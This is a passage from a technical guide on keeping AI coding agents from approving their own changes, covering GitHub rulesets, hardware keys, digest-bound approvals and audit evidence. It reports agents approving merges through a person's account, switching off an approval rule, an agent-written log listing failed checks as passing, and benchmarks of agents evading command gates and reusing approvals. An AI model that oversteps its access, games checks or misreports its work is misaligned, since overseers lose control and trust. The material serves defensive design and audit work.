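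A CODEOWNERS file lists which accounts own which paths, and small errors in it can leave code unprotected. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, when several lines match a path, the last one applies. If that line names nobody, any user with write access can approve the change. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax, assigns no owner when a named account doesn't exist, and ignores the whole file if it exceeds 3 MB. These problems could be easy to miss, so a team should check automatically for paths without an owner.

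The CODEOWNERS file itself needs a code owner. GitHub uses the version on a pull request's base branch, so editing the file in a pull request doesn't change who can approve that pull request. Once the edit is merged, however, it changes who can approve later ones.

GitHub may not let an app be a code owner. 0gajun asked about this in *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?* and was told it wasn't supported, and other users were still asking for it three years later. A team shouldn't rely on that limit, because GitHub could lift it and because it doesn't exclude an agent that logs in through an ordinary user account.

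One owner's approval is enough, even if the file names several. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a stricter rule, which requires a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files. For example, a company could require two approvals from its security team for changes to login code.

### The person who asked for the change

A human code owner might still be the person who told the agent what to write. Suppose Alice wants to remove a limit on refunds. If she writes the change and opens the pull request, GitHub won't let her approve it. If an agent does both for her and her approval counts, she can remove the limit without anyone else seeing the change. Alice chose what the change would do, so separation of duties requires treating her as one of the change's authors.

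GitHub does not count the requester's approval of changes made by Copilot's coding agent, as *Review output from Copilot* explains. It also lists the requester as co-author of the agent's commits. In its advice to large companies, GitHub calls this person the "first-line reviewer and co-author" and says that whoever approves the change shares responsibility for it. The requester should still review the work, but someone else has to sign off on it.

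The rule is less clear when a second person directs Copilot. Anyone with write access can do this by commenting on an existing pull request, and GitHub then records that person as a co-author. But GitHub describes the ban on approval as applying to the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request. If the ban covers only that user, the second person could direct a rewrite through comments and then approve it. This could happen often, since Duma and colleagues found that reviewers frequently use comments to direct agents.

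GitHub documents the requester rule only for its own agent. A team that uses another company's agent can get a similar result by requiring approvals from two people, because at most one of them can be the requester. Both approvals must come from a team made up only of people. Otherwise, the requester and a reviewing agent could each supply one.

GitHub stops people from approving pull requests they opened themselves, but Bob could also push a commit to a pull request that an agent opened and then approve it. The last-push rule prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than whoever pushed most recently. However, Bob could easily get around the rule by asking the agent to fix a spelling mistake after he pushes his code, which would make the agent the last to push. Requiring two people covers this case as well.

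Bashi had the last-push rule switched off. Manji's account had made the last push on some of the 71 changes it approved, but only to bring the branch up to date. He hasn't tested whether GitHub would count an update like that as the last push.

### Credentials that only people can use

All these rules compare accounts, so they fail if an agent can use a person's account. An agent on an engineer's laptop can often read access tokens stored there, or work in a browser where the engineer has already logged in. Anthropic's engineers now write code on remote virtual machines that can reach only approved internet addresses, according to Clinton. Such a setup can also keep agents away from approval credentials, as long as nobody copies them onto the virtual machines.

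A hardware security key makes a person's credentials harder for an agent to use. It is a small device that holds a private key and never releases it. When someone logs in, the website sends a fresh random number for the device to sign. Software can start this request, but the device signs only after a person touches it. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for these keys, the signed reply also covers the site's address and markers showing that the device detected a touch and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint.

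Touching a security key proves only that somebody was at the device. A PIN or fingerprint check gives better evidence of who it was, but neither shows that the person read the change. Most keys have no screen, so an agent that controls the browser could show the person one request while their touch authorises another. If a site asks for the key only at login, anything that can use the open session can approve changes without another touch.

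Signed commits don't solve the problem either. A team can require them, but Copilot signs its commits too, and GitHub labels them "Verified".

Some industrial controllers have a physical key switch that staff must turn before anyone can load new logic. The switch protects the controller only if staff turn it back afterwards. In 2017, attackers loaded malicious code onto safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where staff had left the switch in the programming position.

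### Enforcing the rule where the action happens

A rule is much harder to avoid if the system applies it at the point where a change takes effect. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system of this kind for the documents that agents consult, such as company policies. In its governed mode, a new document starts as a draft, and agents can use only published versions. If *α*(*v*) is the author of version *v*, a reviewer *p* can publish it only if

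*p* ≠ *α*(*v*).

ContextNest checks this in the interface that programs use to change a document's status, rather than on the page with the approve button, so an agent that bypasses the page and sends its request directly is still refused.

ContextNest's approval rule is off by default. In ungoverned mode, ContextNest approves new documents as soon as someone creates them. A single configuration setting determines the mode, so anyone who can edit that setting, or the file that assigns reviewers, controls the gate. Sulpovar and colleagues exclude impersonation from their threat model, so an agent using a reviewer's account would pass the gate. Their experiments measured how agents' documents were retrieved and did not test the approval rule.

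A company can also keep the credentials in a separate approval application. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a pattern in which an automated workflow pauses before a risky action and sends the application a token identifying the paused task. The application shows a reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences. When the reviewer decides, the application uses its own credentials to return the token with a success or failure message, and the workflow continues or stops. The company could have the application ask for a hardware-key touch at each decision, which would tie the touch to that approval instead of the morning's login.

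This protects the gate only if the agent can't send the success message itself or log in to the application as a reviewer. AWS also offers a simpler confirmation prompt, which it considers better suited to tools whose user is also the approver. The prompt lets the user reject an action, but no second person reviews it.

Reviewers may also approve a pattern of actions once, so that later actions matching it need no new approval. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command or resource, and never giving one that covers every action of a given type.

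### Requiring several people to sign

In the AWS pattern, whoever takes over the approval application can approve anything. Threshold signatures avoid relying on one holder by dividing a signing key among *n* holders and requiring any *t* of them to sign together.

A straight line can divide a secret among three people so that any two of them can recover it. If the secret is 7, choose a line that passes through 7 when *x* is 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and find the 7, but one point alone is consistent with any possible secret. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime. The holders never need to reassemble the signing key, because each one produces part of a signature and the parts combine into a signature that anyone can check with one public key.

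If production servers run only releases signed in this way, an agent that takes over the repository still can't release its code unless it can also change how the servers check signatures. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each of three shares, the chance of obtaining at least two is about 0.7%. But if all three people keep their shares on laptops that run the same agent, one fault could expose all three shares.

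The mathematics doesn't prove that any holder is a person. In many schemes, the finished signature also doesn't show which holders took part, so the company has to record that separately.

### Settings and files that agents can't change

On GitHub, repository administrators can create, edit and delete rulesets, the newer form of branch protection. So can anyone with a custom role that includes editing rules, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. An agent should have neither role. A ruleset can also list apps that may bypass it, so a team needs to check that no agent is on that list. If the company sets the rules for its whole organisation, administrators of individual repositories can't loosen them.

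Ordinary write access can be enough to weaken a gate. On GitHub, if a reviewer has requested changes and isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss that review, so an agent with this access could override a person's objection. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams or apps. GitHub also lets any person or integration with write access mark a required check as passed, unless an administrator specifies which app must report the result.

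An agent that can't edit the rules may still be able to edit the files that define its own behaviour. GitHub recommends requiring human review of changes to instruction files such as AGENTS.md, files that give agents particular skills, and files that list the outside tools they can use. The scripts that the required checks run need the same protection, because an agent that rewrites a test can make the check pass without changing any setting.

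Human review protects only the version on the shared branch. An agent may already be following its edited instructions on its own working branch, and memory files outside the repository never go through review. A company has to protect those with file permissions, much as L3M stores its record of approved Makefiles where no agent can write. GitHub warns that its allowlist of tool servers checks only server names, can be bypassed, and doesn't apply to Copilot's cloud agent.

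### A configuration for three engineers

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol work in one GitHub repository with agents from another company. The ruleset on main requires two approvals from a team that contains only their three everyday accounts. It cancels approvals when new commits arrive, requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed last, and applies to administrators. A merge queue then tests each approved change against the latest version of main before merging it.

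| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing agent, with its own app | Push to working branches, open pull requests, answer comments | Push directly to main, supply a required approval, edit settings |
| Reviewing agent, with its own app | Read code, comment, report the result of its review | Push code, supply a required approval, dismiss a person's review |
| Alice, Bob and Carol, through everyday accounts with hardware keys | Request changes from agents, review, approve | Supply both approvals, edit settings |
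| Alice and Carol, through separate administrator accounts | Edit rulesets, the approving team and agents' permissions | Supply a required approval, log in on machines that run agents |
| Merge queue | Merge changes that meet every condition | Waive a condition |
| Dependency bot | Open pull requests | Bypass the ruleset |

If Alice asks the writing agent to change the refund code, the agent opens a pull request under its own name, and the reviewing agent comments on it. Alice checks that the change does what she wanted and approves it. Bob, who had no part in the request, gives the second approval. The team can also add a gate at deployment with an option, introduced in GitHub's *Actions* (2023), that stops whoever triggers a deployment from approving it.

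A second approval takes a lot of reviewers' time. Bashi merged about 129 pull requests a week after its approval rule took effect. If each needed two approvals, three reviewers would each have to give about 17 a day, which would take nearly three hours at ten minutes per approval. A team could require approval from two people only for high-risk files, but the requester could then be the only person to see a routine change. Or it could build a required check that looks up who started the agent's session and passes only if someone else has approved. One independent approval would then be enough, provided that agents can't alter the record of who made the request.

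Alice or Carol, acting alone, could still loosen the rules through an administrator account. An automatic alert to Bob would expose this, but only after the rules had changed.

### Emergencies, dependency updates and one-person teams

During an outage at night, nobody may be available to give the second approval. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to another reviewer and, if nobody responds, defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. Blocking may be the wrong outcome if the action is meant to fix the outage.

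An emergency rule can let one person act alone without giving agents that power. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a role in a standard for payments involving agents. Its optional "override signer" can authorise exceptional steps under set conditions and must be the human user. In the three-engineer team, an agent could write and test the repair, and the engineer on call could merge it with an emergency account that requires a hardware key. Each use of the account would alert the other two engineers, and one of them would review the change the next working day. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all.

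Dependency updates are so frequent and repetitive that teams may want to exempt them from human approval. GitHub lets administrators add Dependabot, its dependency-update bot, to a ruleset's bypass list, which lets it merge changes to protected branches. The bot is then both author and executor, and a malicious release of an outside package could enter the code without a signer's approval. Leaving the dependency files without a code owner is also risky, since an agent with write access might then be able to approve changes to them.

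At Bashi, the exemption would have saved reviewers little time. Twelve dependency updates merged in the 2.7 weeks after its approval rule took effect, all with a valid approval and a passing check. One person could review four or five updates a week in a single sitting. A company with hundreds of repositories has a better reason to automate the approval. It could still limit automation to minor updates from chosen suppliers and delay them by a few days, so that others have time to find a bad release.

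A one-person team can keep its agents from signing but can't provide a second human signer. If a repository requires one approval and its only developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub's requester rule leaves nobody who can approve it, so the developer has to drop the requirement or bypass it. ContextNest's ungoverned mode, which Sulpovar and colleagues recommend for single authors, also drops the approval rule.

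Such a developer can still give agents their own identities and reserve merging for an account that no agent can use. This prevents an agent from releasing its own work, but it doesn't protect customers from the developer's mistakes or dishonesty. For files that handle payments or customers' data, the developer could pay an outside engineer to be the second signer and make that engineer the only code owner of those files.

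## Binding an approval to the exact change it covers

Even if only people can sign approvals, the change that takes effect may not be the one they approved. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes refund records more than seven years old, and Bob reads and approves it. The agent then changes "seven" to "one". If the executor checks only that Bob approved the refund clean-up, it will run the new script and delete another six years of records without anyone's approval.

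*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults like this in three agent products, whose developers have since fixed the problems. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

GitHub can cancel approvals when new commits arrive, which prevents the simplest way of altering a change after approval. Manji found that this affected a quarter of pull requests under Bashi's approval rule. Scripts, payments and plant changes that don't go through GitHub need their own protection.

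### From proposal to execution

The usual remedy is to tie the approval to a digest of the change. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns any file into 64 characters. Capitalizing one letter gives a completely different digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes a detailed scheme of this kind. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and has no official standing. Applied to Bob's script and slightly simplified, it works as follows:

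1. The agent submits the script, the name of the database and any settings. The gate arranges these in a standard order, so that the same action always gives the same digest, and computes the digest itself.
2. The gate shows Bob the action, using the data from which it computed the digest and not a description supplied by the agent.
3. Bob approves, and a key that the agent can't use signs a record of the approval.
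4. Just before running the script, the executor recomputes the digest from what it is about to run and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks Bob's signature and the expiry time.
5. The executor marks the approval as used and runs the script.

| Field in the record | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Bob | Approval by someone without authority, or by the change's author |
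| Digest | 9f2c… | Running a different script, or the same script on another database |
| Purpose | Permanent deletion of old refund records | Using the approval for a different decision |
| Time of approval | 14:00 | Passing off a later approval as an earlier one |
| Expiry | 14:15 | Running the script long after Bob looked at it |
| Random number | Different for every approval | Using the approval twice |

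If the agent changes a single byte of the script after Bob approves it, the comparison in step 4 fails and the script doesn't run. The agent can't get past this check by putting the new digest in the record, because Bob's signature covers the whole record and would no longer match.

If the agent presents the same approval twice, the digest and signature are still correct the second time. The executor refuses the second request only because it has already marked the approval's random number as used. It must check and mark the number in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the executor marks the number as used. As Schrock points out, executors must also share one list of used approvals, since two servers with separate lists would each accept Bob's approval once.

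A script may also crash halfway. In *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for setting agents' permissions, an attempt uses up the approval even if the action fails. Bob would then have to approve a second attempt. This is inconvenient but sensible, because the first attempt may have deleted some of the records.

When a change needs two signatures, an attacker might try to combine Bob's signature from Monday's attempt with Carol's from Tuesday's. Schrock prevents this by giving each attempt its own random number, which both signatures must cover.

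The digest protects only what goes into it. If Bob's script reads its cut-off date from a separate file that the digest leaves out, an agent can change the date without invalidating the approval. The L3M system closes this gap for Makefiles by including the scripts they call in the digest, and Eisenach and colleagues also prevent the model from supplying arguments when an approved Makefile runs. But the more a digest covers, the more often a signer will have to approve a change again after a harmless edit.

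The expiry time needs similar judgement. Schrock's example allows 15 minutes, which suits a script that is ready to run but not a furnace update that has to wait for next month's planned stop. A plant could set a longer limit and have the technician compare digests just before loading the new logic.

### When an approval no longer applies

Suppose Bob learns at 14:05 that the auditors still need the old records, and he withdraws his approval. The script hasn't changed, so its digest still matches. The executor therefore also has to check that the approval still stands when the script takes effect. Santos-Grueiro calls this check commit-time authorization.

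Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition, because otherwise different approvals could satisfy different conditions. Suppose Bob approves a change to version 7 of a customer's record. Someone else then updates the record to version 8, and Carol approves the change for that version but later withdraws her approval. If the executor checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names the current version, Bob's approval passes the first check and Carol's passes the second, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

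The approval records and the database may belong to different systems, so Bob could withdraw his approval after the executor checks it but before the database changes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a short-lived permit for that exact action, and the database uses up the permit in the same operation that makes the change.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would respect a withdrawn approval without such a gate. The instructions stated the rule, but all five models mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions when nothing alerted them to a change, even when they could have looked it up. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

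In a set of coding tasks, a publishing step that didn't check the approval accepted all 12 changes to a live system after someone had withdrawn permission, while one that did check accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases where the check blocked a change, the agents then published to a test environment, which the instructions named as a fallback and for which they had separate permission. The check added less than a millisecond on average to each complete operation.

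### Jing's four-role system

Jing (September 2026) built digest checks and single-use approvals into a system for agents that run commands on a computer. The system has four roles:

- A planner drafts an action.
- A policy gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person.
- An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- An auditor later reviews the log.

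The planner corresponds to the author of a change, and the gate takes the signer's place except when it asks a person.

Jing compared eight versions of the system, from direct execution with no controls to the deployed version, on 313 cases in five groups.

| Group | Cases | Result for the deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Refused 11.1% |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Allowed 23.0% |
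| Attempts to get around the rules | 122, of which 117 could run | Allowed 7.7% |
| Changes after approval and misuse of approvals | 31 | Blocked 90.3% |
| Faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 | Refused to act in 87.5% |

Jing's main result, a fall in successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, covers only the attempts to get around the rules. Under direct execution, 115 of those 117 attempts succeeded. A gate that checked the text of commands stopped 64 of the 115, and the rest of the design stopped another 15, leaving a success rate of 30.8%. The operating-system sandbox stopped 27 more, which lowered the rate to 7.7%. The sandbox accounts for about a quarter of the total fall and stopped three quarters of the attempts that the other controls missed.

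Adding the exact-byte check stopped none of these attacks, because they changed nothing after approval. The fall to 7.7% is therefore no evidence for that check. Better evidence comes from the 31 cases of altered changes and misused approvals, where the check raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since none of those five was among the five the model had predicted. Stronger evidence comes from running 88 attacks both with the sandbox on and with it off. Switching it off let 45 more succeed, and no attack succeeded only with it on.

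The drawback was that the sandbox refused six of the 54 normal tasks. The policy gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox covered fewer folders than the gate's rules. Making both cover the same folders would probably prevent some of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

### Instructions without a gate

Jing tested the instruction to require approval on Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged 150 cases five times. With no gate to enforce the instruction, the models permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations (78.1%).

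This may be less of a problem for a company with attentive signers. In the main results, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. By that count, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, although about a third of its answers across all cases were requests for approval. The 78.1% is therefore close to a worst case in which someone always says yes. That case is plausible, since Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Jing counts its own system's requests the same way, although a careful person might have refused some of the dangerous operations that the system sent for approval.

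The models also erred in different directions. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. On normal work, Claude Opus 5 required human confirmation for 28.0% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 62.7%. A company that relied on instructions could therefore get a different approval policy whenever it changed models.

### Two defects that testing exposed

Jing's first version used a digest that covered the agent's structured description of what it intended to do, but not the file that would run. An agent could therefore get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the gate record a digest of the file itself and the executor check it again before running the file. After this change, none of the seven attempts worked.

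A later version accepted some approvals that an agent had already used, blocking only 77.8% of attempts at reuse. It blocked all of them once Jing made each approval valid for a single use. The executor itself now records that use, because if a separate clean-up step did this and failed, the approval could become usable again without anyone noticing.

By running the benchmark, Jing found both defects, a fault that lost log entries, and another that made the gate refuse valid requests. Reviewing the design had revealed none of them. The reusable approval was particularly easy to miss because each use looked like an ordinary approved action. An organisation can test its own gate in the same way by replacing a harmless file after approval and by presenting a used approval again, both of which the gate should reject.

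### Approval of one risk but not another

Bob may be qualified to judge whether the script deletes the right records, but not whether it will block customers' payments while it runs. A GitHub approval doesn't record which of these risks the reviewer considered. A gate that requires two approvals could therefore pass even if both reviewers checked only the records.

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes typed approvals, each of which states the type of decision, the approver's role, and the version, digest and time. An approval of one risk can't count as approval of another unless a written policy allows it. In Liu's example, a specialist confirms that version 3 of a report is faithful to its sources. That approval doesn't permit anyone to send the report to a customer or publish the larger release that contains it.

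For Bob's script, the gate could require one approval for the choice of records and another for the effect on payments, each from someone in the right role. Changing the script would cancel both. If Bob held both roles, he might give both approvals without considering each risk separately, so separate approval types help most when the risks need different expertise.

Schema Docs, a document-exchange product that Liu studied, already separates several kinds of approval, including those for checking formulas and sending files out. Liu hasn't yet compared the full proposal with simpler checks, so nobody knows how many mistakes it would prevent or how much work it would add.

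### The Bybit theft

Signers can approve a change they never saw, even when the digest matches. North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit required at least three people to approve a transfer from the affected wallet. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer from offline storage to a wallet connected to the internet.

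Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that attackers altered the website of an outside service Bybit used to collect signatures. The signers reviewed what looked like an ordinary transfer, but their approvals gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices holding the signers' keys may have shown details of the real request, but in a form that people could hardly read.

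In Bob's example, this would be a failure of step 2, where the gate shows him the action. The later checks would all have passed, because authorised people had signed the request the system carried out. Requiring three signatures gave little protection because all three signers relied on the same website. An agent that controls an engineer's browser could mislead a signer in the same way.

The weakness is common in cryptocurrency. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes wallet signing as a process built for computers to verify, in which people approve operations they rarely understand. Software reviewers are better off because they can read a diff, but many rely on a summary, which the agent that wrote the change may also have written.

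Rivas and colleagues suggest using a wallet that permits only ordinary transfers, so that a signing device can describe each one in plain language. They also suggest an automatic check against preset policies, which doesn't depend on what the signers see. For database changes, a company could run the script on a copy of the data and show Bob, on a separate device, how many records it would delete from each table. If he expected 4,000 deletions and saw 400,000, he could stop the change without understanding the code.

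Schrock's scheme can also include a digest of what the signing program displayed. The digest is evidence that the displayed text matched the action, but Schrock acknowledges that it doesn't prove the text reached the screen or that the person understood it.

Suppose the law requires the company to keep refund records for ten years, but Bob doesn't know this when he approves a script that deletes those older than seven. The digest matches, his signature is valid, and the executor runs the script once, as he approved. The approval record shows exactly which script he signed, but not whether he read it or thought about how long the company had to keep the records.

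## What evidence of separation an auditor can test

The record of Bob's approval covers one script, but an auditor has to judge whether separation held across months of changes, mostly from records that the company supplies. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 audits* explains that a Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A Type 1 report describes a single date, so one dated 16 October wouldn't have covered the days when agents at Bashi AI switched off the approval rule.

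The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, contains the usual auditor's opinion, statement by management, description of the system, and controls under each criterion. An agent's approval is useful evidence only if it matches the control in management's description of the system.

### From a list of changes to a conclusion

The auditor first defines the population, which is every change the control should have covered during the period. Manji expects the population for Bashi to be the five production releases and the changes in them.

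AI reviewers enlarge the population of changes that an auditor samples from. The audit firm BDO advises in *Artificial Intelligence* that the usual controls over access, program changes, operations and development still apply, but may need to extend to models, agents and the software that coordinates them. An auditor who lists only merged pull requests would miss a new prompt or model for an AI reviewer that can approve changes. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) adds that companies may struggle to keep a complete inventory of agents when staff across the business create them.

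Next, the auditor checks that the list is complete, because nobody can sample a change that isn't on it. This requires a second source that records changes even when someone skips the gate. Manji compared the commits on main with the list of merged pull requests and found seven commits that had gone in directly, all during the repository's first two days. In a plant, the auditor could compare the controller's own record of program downloads with the folder of signed forms.

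The auditor then usually draws a sample. If four of 1,000 merges lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Even if every merge in the sample had approval, up to 11% of all merges could still lack it, at 95% confidence. A program can check all 1,000 for an approval, so auditors can reserve sampling for questions that need judgement, such as whether the signer examined the change.

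A larger sample wouldn't have exposed the problem at Bashi. Of the 263 merges into main, 71 relied on approvals submitted by agents. A sample of 25 merges would have included about seven of these, and all of them would have looked valid.

To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would keep author and signer apart if it worked as described. For example, the auditor can have an agent approve a harmless pull request in a test repository with the same settings. If the company reserves approval for people, the gate should still block the merge.

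Auditors test whether a control operates by interviewing people, watching them work, inspecting records, and repeating some checks themselves. Agents make the interviews and repeated checks less useful. Manji can't say which of the 71 approvals reflected his own decisions, and an AI reviewer may give a different verdict when an auditor reruns it.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a partial remedy at Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data. More than a dozen specialised AI reviewers produce findings, and a small conventional program turns those findings into a verdict. An auditor could rerun the program on stored findings and should get the same verdict, but that wouldn't show whether the AI reviewers had found the faults that mattered.

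### The records behind each answer

Manji matches five questions that an auditor is likely to ask with the GitHub records that answer them.

| Auditor's question | GitHub record | What it can't show | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Approving account, state of the review, time | Whether a person or an agent decided, and whether an agent submitted the approval | Separate identities for agents; the session and decision behind each approval |
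| Did the approved version merge? | Version named in the review, and last version in the pull request | Whether the approval covers a change combined from several pull requests | The branch each merge went into; approval of the final combined version |
| Did the required tests pass first? | Version tested, start and finish times, result | What the required check contained at the time | The check's list of jobs for each period; the exact run that a merge script relied on |
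| Did anything go round the gate? | Current branch protection settings | Past settings; merges into unprotected branches | Every settings change, with its time and reason; results for each branch |
| Who merged it? | Merging account, time | Whether a person, script or agent merged it, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction it followed |

The third question is harder than it looks because two changes with the same green mark may have passed different tests. Bashi's required check was a single job until 7 October, when the team split it into several jobs and kept the old name. The next day, the team added a database security test that runs only after merging. A team could also remove most of a check without changing its name.

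Exported records can also mislead an auditor who counts approvals without excluding those that GitHub later cancelled. For 51 of Bashi's 106 cancelled approvals, the version the reviewer approved was no longer in the pull request's history because someone had rewritten the branch. That makes it harder to compare what the reviewer saw with what merged.

### Why an agent's own log isn't independent evidence

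Having agents log each decision would not fill the gap in the first row, because the log would repeat an agent's claims without verifying them. An agent that approves a change could write "Manji accepted this at 14:02" even if it had misunderstood Manji or followed an attacker's planted instructions. Bashi's change log, which agents helped to write, had this weakness when it listed three failed checks as passing.

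Manji argues that a decision record counts as evidence only if it comes through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval from an identity that only the person controls. A session number in a review helps only if the platform ties it to the agent's own identity, because otherwise it's another claim by the agent. KPMG warns that shared service accounts, which several programs use under one name, weaken the audit trail.

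Jing's four-role system keeps the gate, its policy and its log where the agent cannot write. Digests of the gate and policy, also stored where the agent cannot write, reveal later edits to either.

Session transcripts are better evidence than a log of decisions because the software saves the commands as the agent runs them. But Bashi's transcripts were on the machine where the sessions ran, so an agent might have been able to edit them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and GitHub's audit log keeps review entries for 180 days. An audit that covers a year would need regular copies of both, stored where agents can't alter or delete them.

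### Proving that no change went round the gate

An auditor can't tell from today's branch protection settings what the settings were last month. Even frequent snapshots can miss a brief change. At Bashi, a script once removed the approval requirement for ten seconds, and a program that read the settings once a minute would have had a one-in-six chance of detecting the change. The company needs the platform to record every settings change, and it needs a copy of that record in a place that agents can't edit. Bashi's GitHub plan didn't give programs access to the audit log.

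Many companies collect audit evidence with compliance software such as Vanta. DeLange's guide to one Vanta test tells customers to require at least one approval on the branch used for their application. Copilot could supply that approval where its approvals count toward the requirement. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* describes data from such tools as an auditor's starting point, "not the final answer".

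Recomputing the result for every merge, as Manji did, is a stronger test. His program counts only each reviewer's latest review and ignores cancelled approvals. It also retrieves every run of the required check, because GitHub's interface returns only the latest run by default, so a rerun could hide an earlier failure.

Running this on 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run it every night. Manji ran it once and suggests that an engineer rerun it as a stronger check. An auditor could go further by running it with read-only access that the company's agents don't share.

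The company should report the results for each branch. From 3 October onward, 97.8% of all merges at Bashi passed, but the overall rate does not show that every failure was on a working branch. An auditor concerned only with production could accept those failures if the combined change later went through the gate.

Even after a perfect result, the auditor still has to test who can use the approving accounts.

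### Signed statements about each step

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about who did what to a given version of a change. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that nobody has altered the attestation, even if it was stored somewhere they don't trust.

in-toto, a system that Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, uses attestations to check a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and how files must pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing digests of the files that went in and came out. For a change to refund code, an agent's key might sign for writing, Bob's for review, and a build server's for turning the code into a working program.

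Before installing the program, a verifier checks the owner's signature and the layout's expiry date. It then checks that each step has enough signatures from permitted keys and that the files match from one step to the next. If someone altered the code after Bob reviewed it, the build server's input wouldn't match the version Bob signed.

The layout separates author from signer only if no key appears on both lists. In a team where Alice and Bob review each other's work, both of their keys need to be on both lists. The verifier would then need an extra rule requiring different people to sign the two steps for each change.

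Source attestations under SLSA, the framework with the two-person rule, come from the platform that stores the code or from a service working with it. A detailed attestation ties a commit's digest to facts such as its repository and branch, the accounts involved, and the controls in force. A shorter one states which SLSA level the commit met. The verifier checks that it trusts the signer, that the digest matches the code it received, that the repository is as expected, and that the level is high enough.

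If the platform issues these statements as each change arrives, they can preserve the settings that GitHub's current page no longer shows. But any confusion about accounts carries over into the statements. If GitHub had signed one for any of the 71 merges, the statement would have named Manji's account as the approver, and the signature would have been valid.

### A log that is intact but incomplete

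Companies can protect a log against later edits by chaining its entries, so that each entry includes the digest of the one before it. The example below uses invented four-character digests.

| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob approved change 41 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Script merged change 41 | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | Carol approved change 42 | b209 | 4fa6 |

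If someone changes "Bob" to "Alice", the first entry's digest becomes, say, 93d0, which no longer matches the 7c1e recorded in the second entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all three digests, but the last one would no longer be 4fa6. An auditor can detect this if someone who doesn't control the log kept a copy of 4fa6. The copy would also reveal a deletion of the third entry, even though the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

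The chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the script merged change 43 without writing an entry, every digest would still match.

Jing found that this kind of gap can arise without an attacker. When two processes wrote to the system's log at the same time, 9.66% of records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight. Another 12 lines were broken. None of this produced an error, and the program that read the log silently skipped lines it couldn't parse.

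The same log had looked complete in Jing's main benchmark, which ran one case at a time. A company that tested its log with a single agent could also wrongly conclude that the log was complete before deploying eight agents. At the eight-writer rate, 1,000 approvals would leave about 687 records, and an auditor who sampled from those records would never see the other 313 approvals.

Jing fixed the loss by making each process lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No records disappeared in five repeated tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also recommends a separate check that counts unreadable lines. To test completeness, an auditor still needs to compare the log with another source, such as the merges in the repository's history.

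### What audit firms and companies say

Audit firms have been cautious about approvals by agents. KPMG warns that a workflow of several agents can merge separate roles into one process, and that the risk is greater when the agents share a model. It recommends adding approval points and naming people to validate critical judgements.

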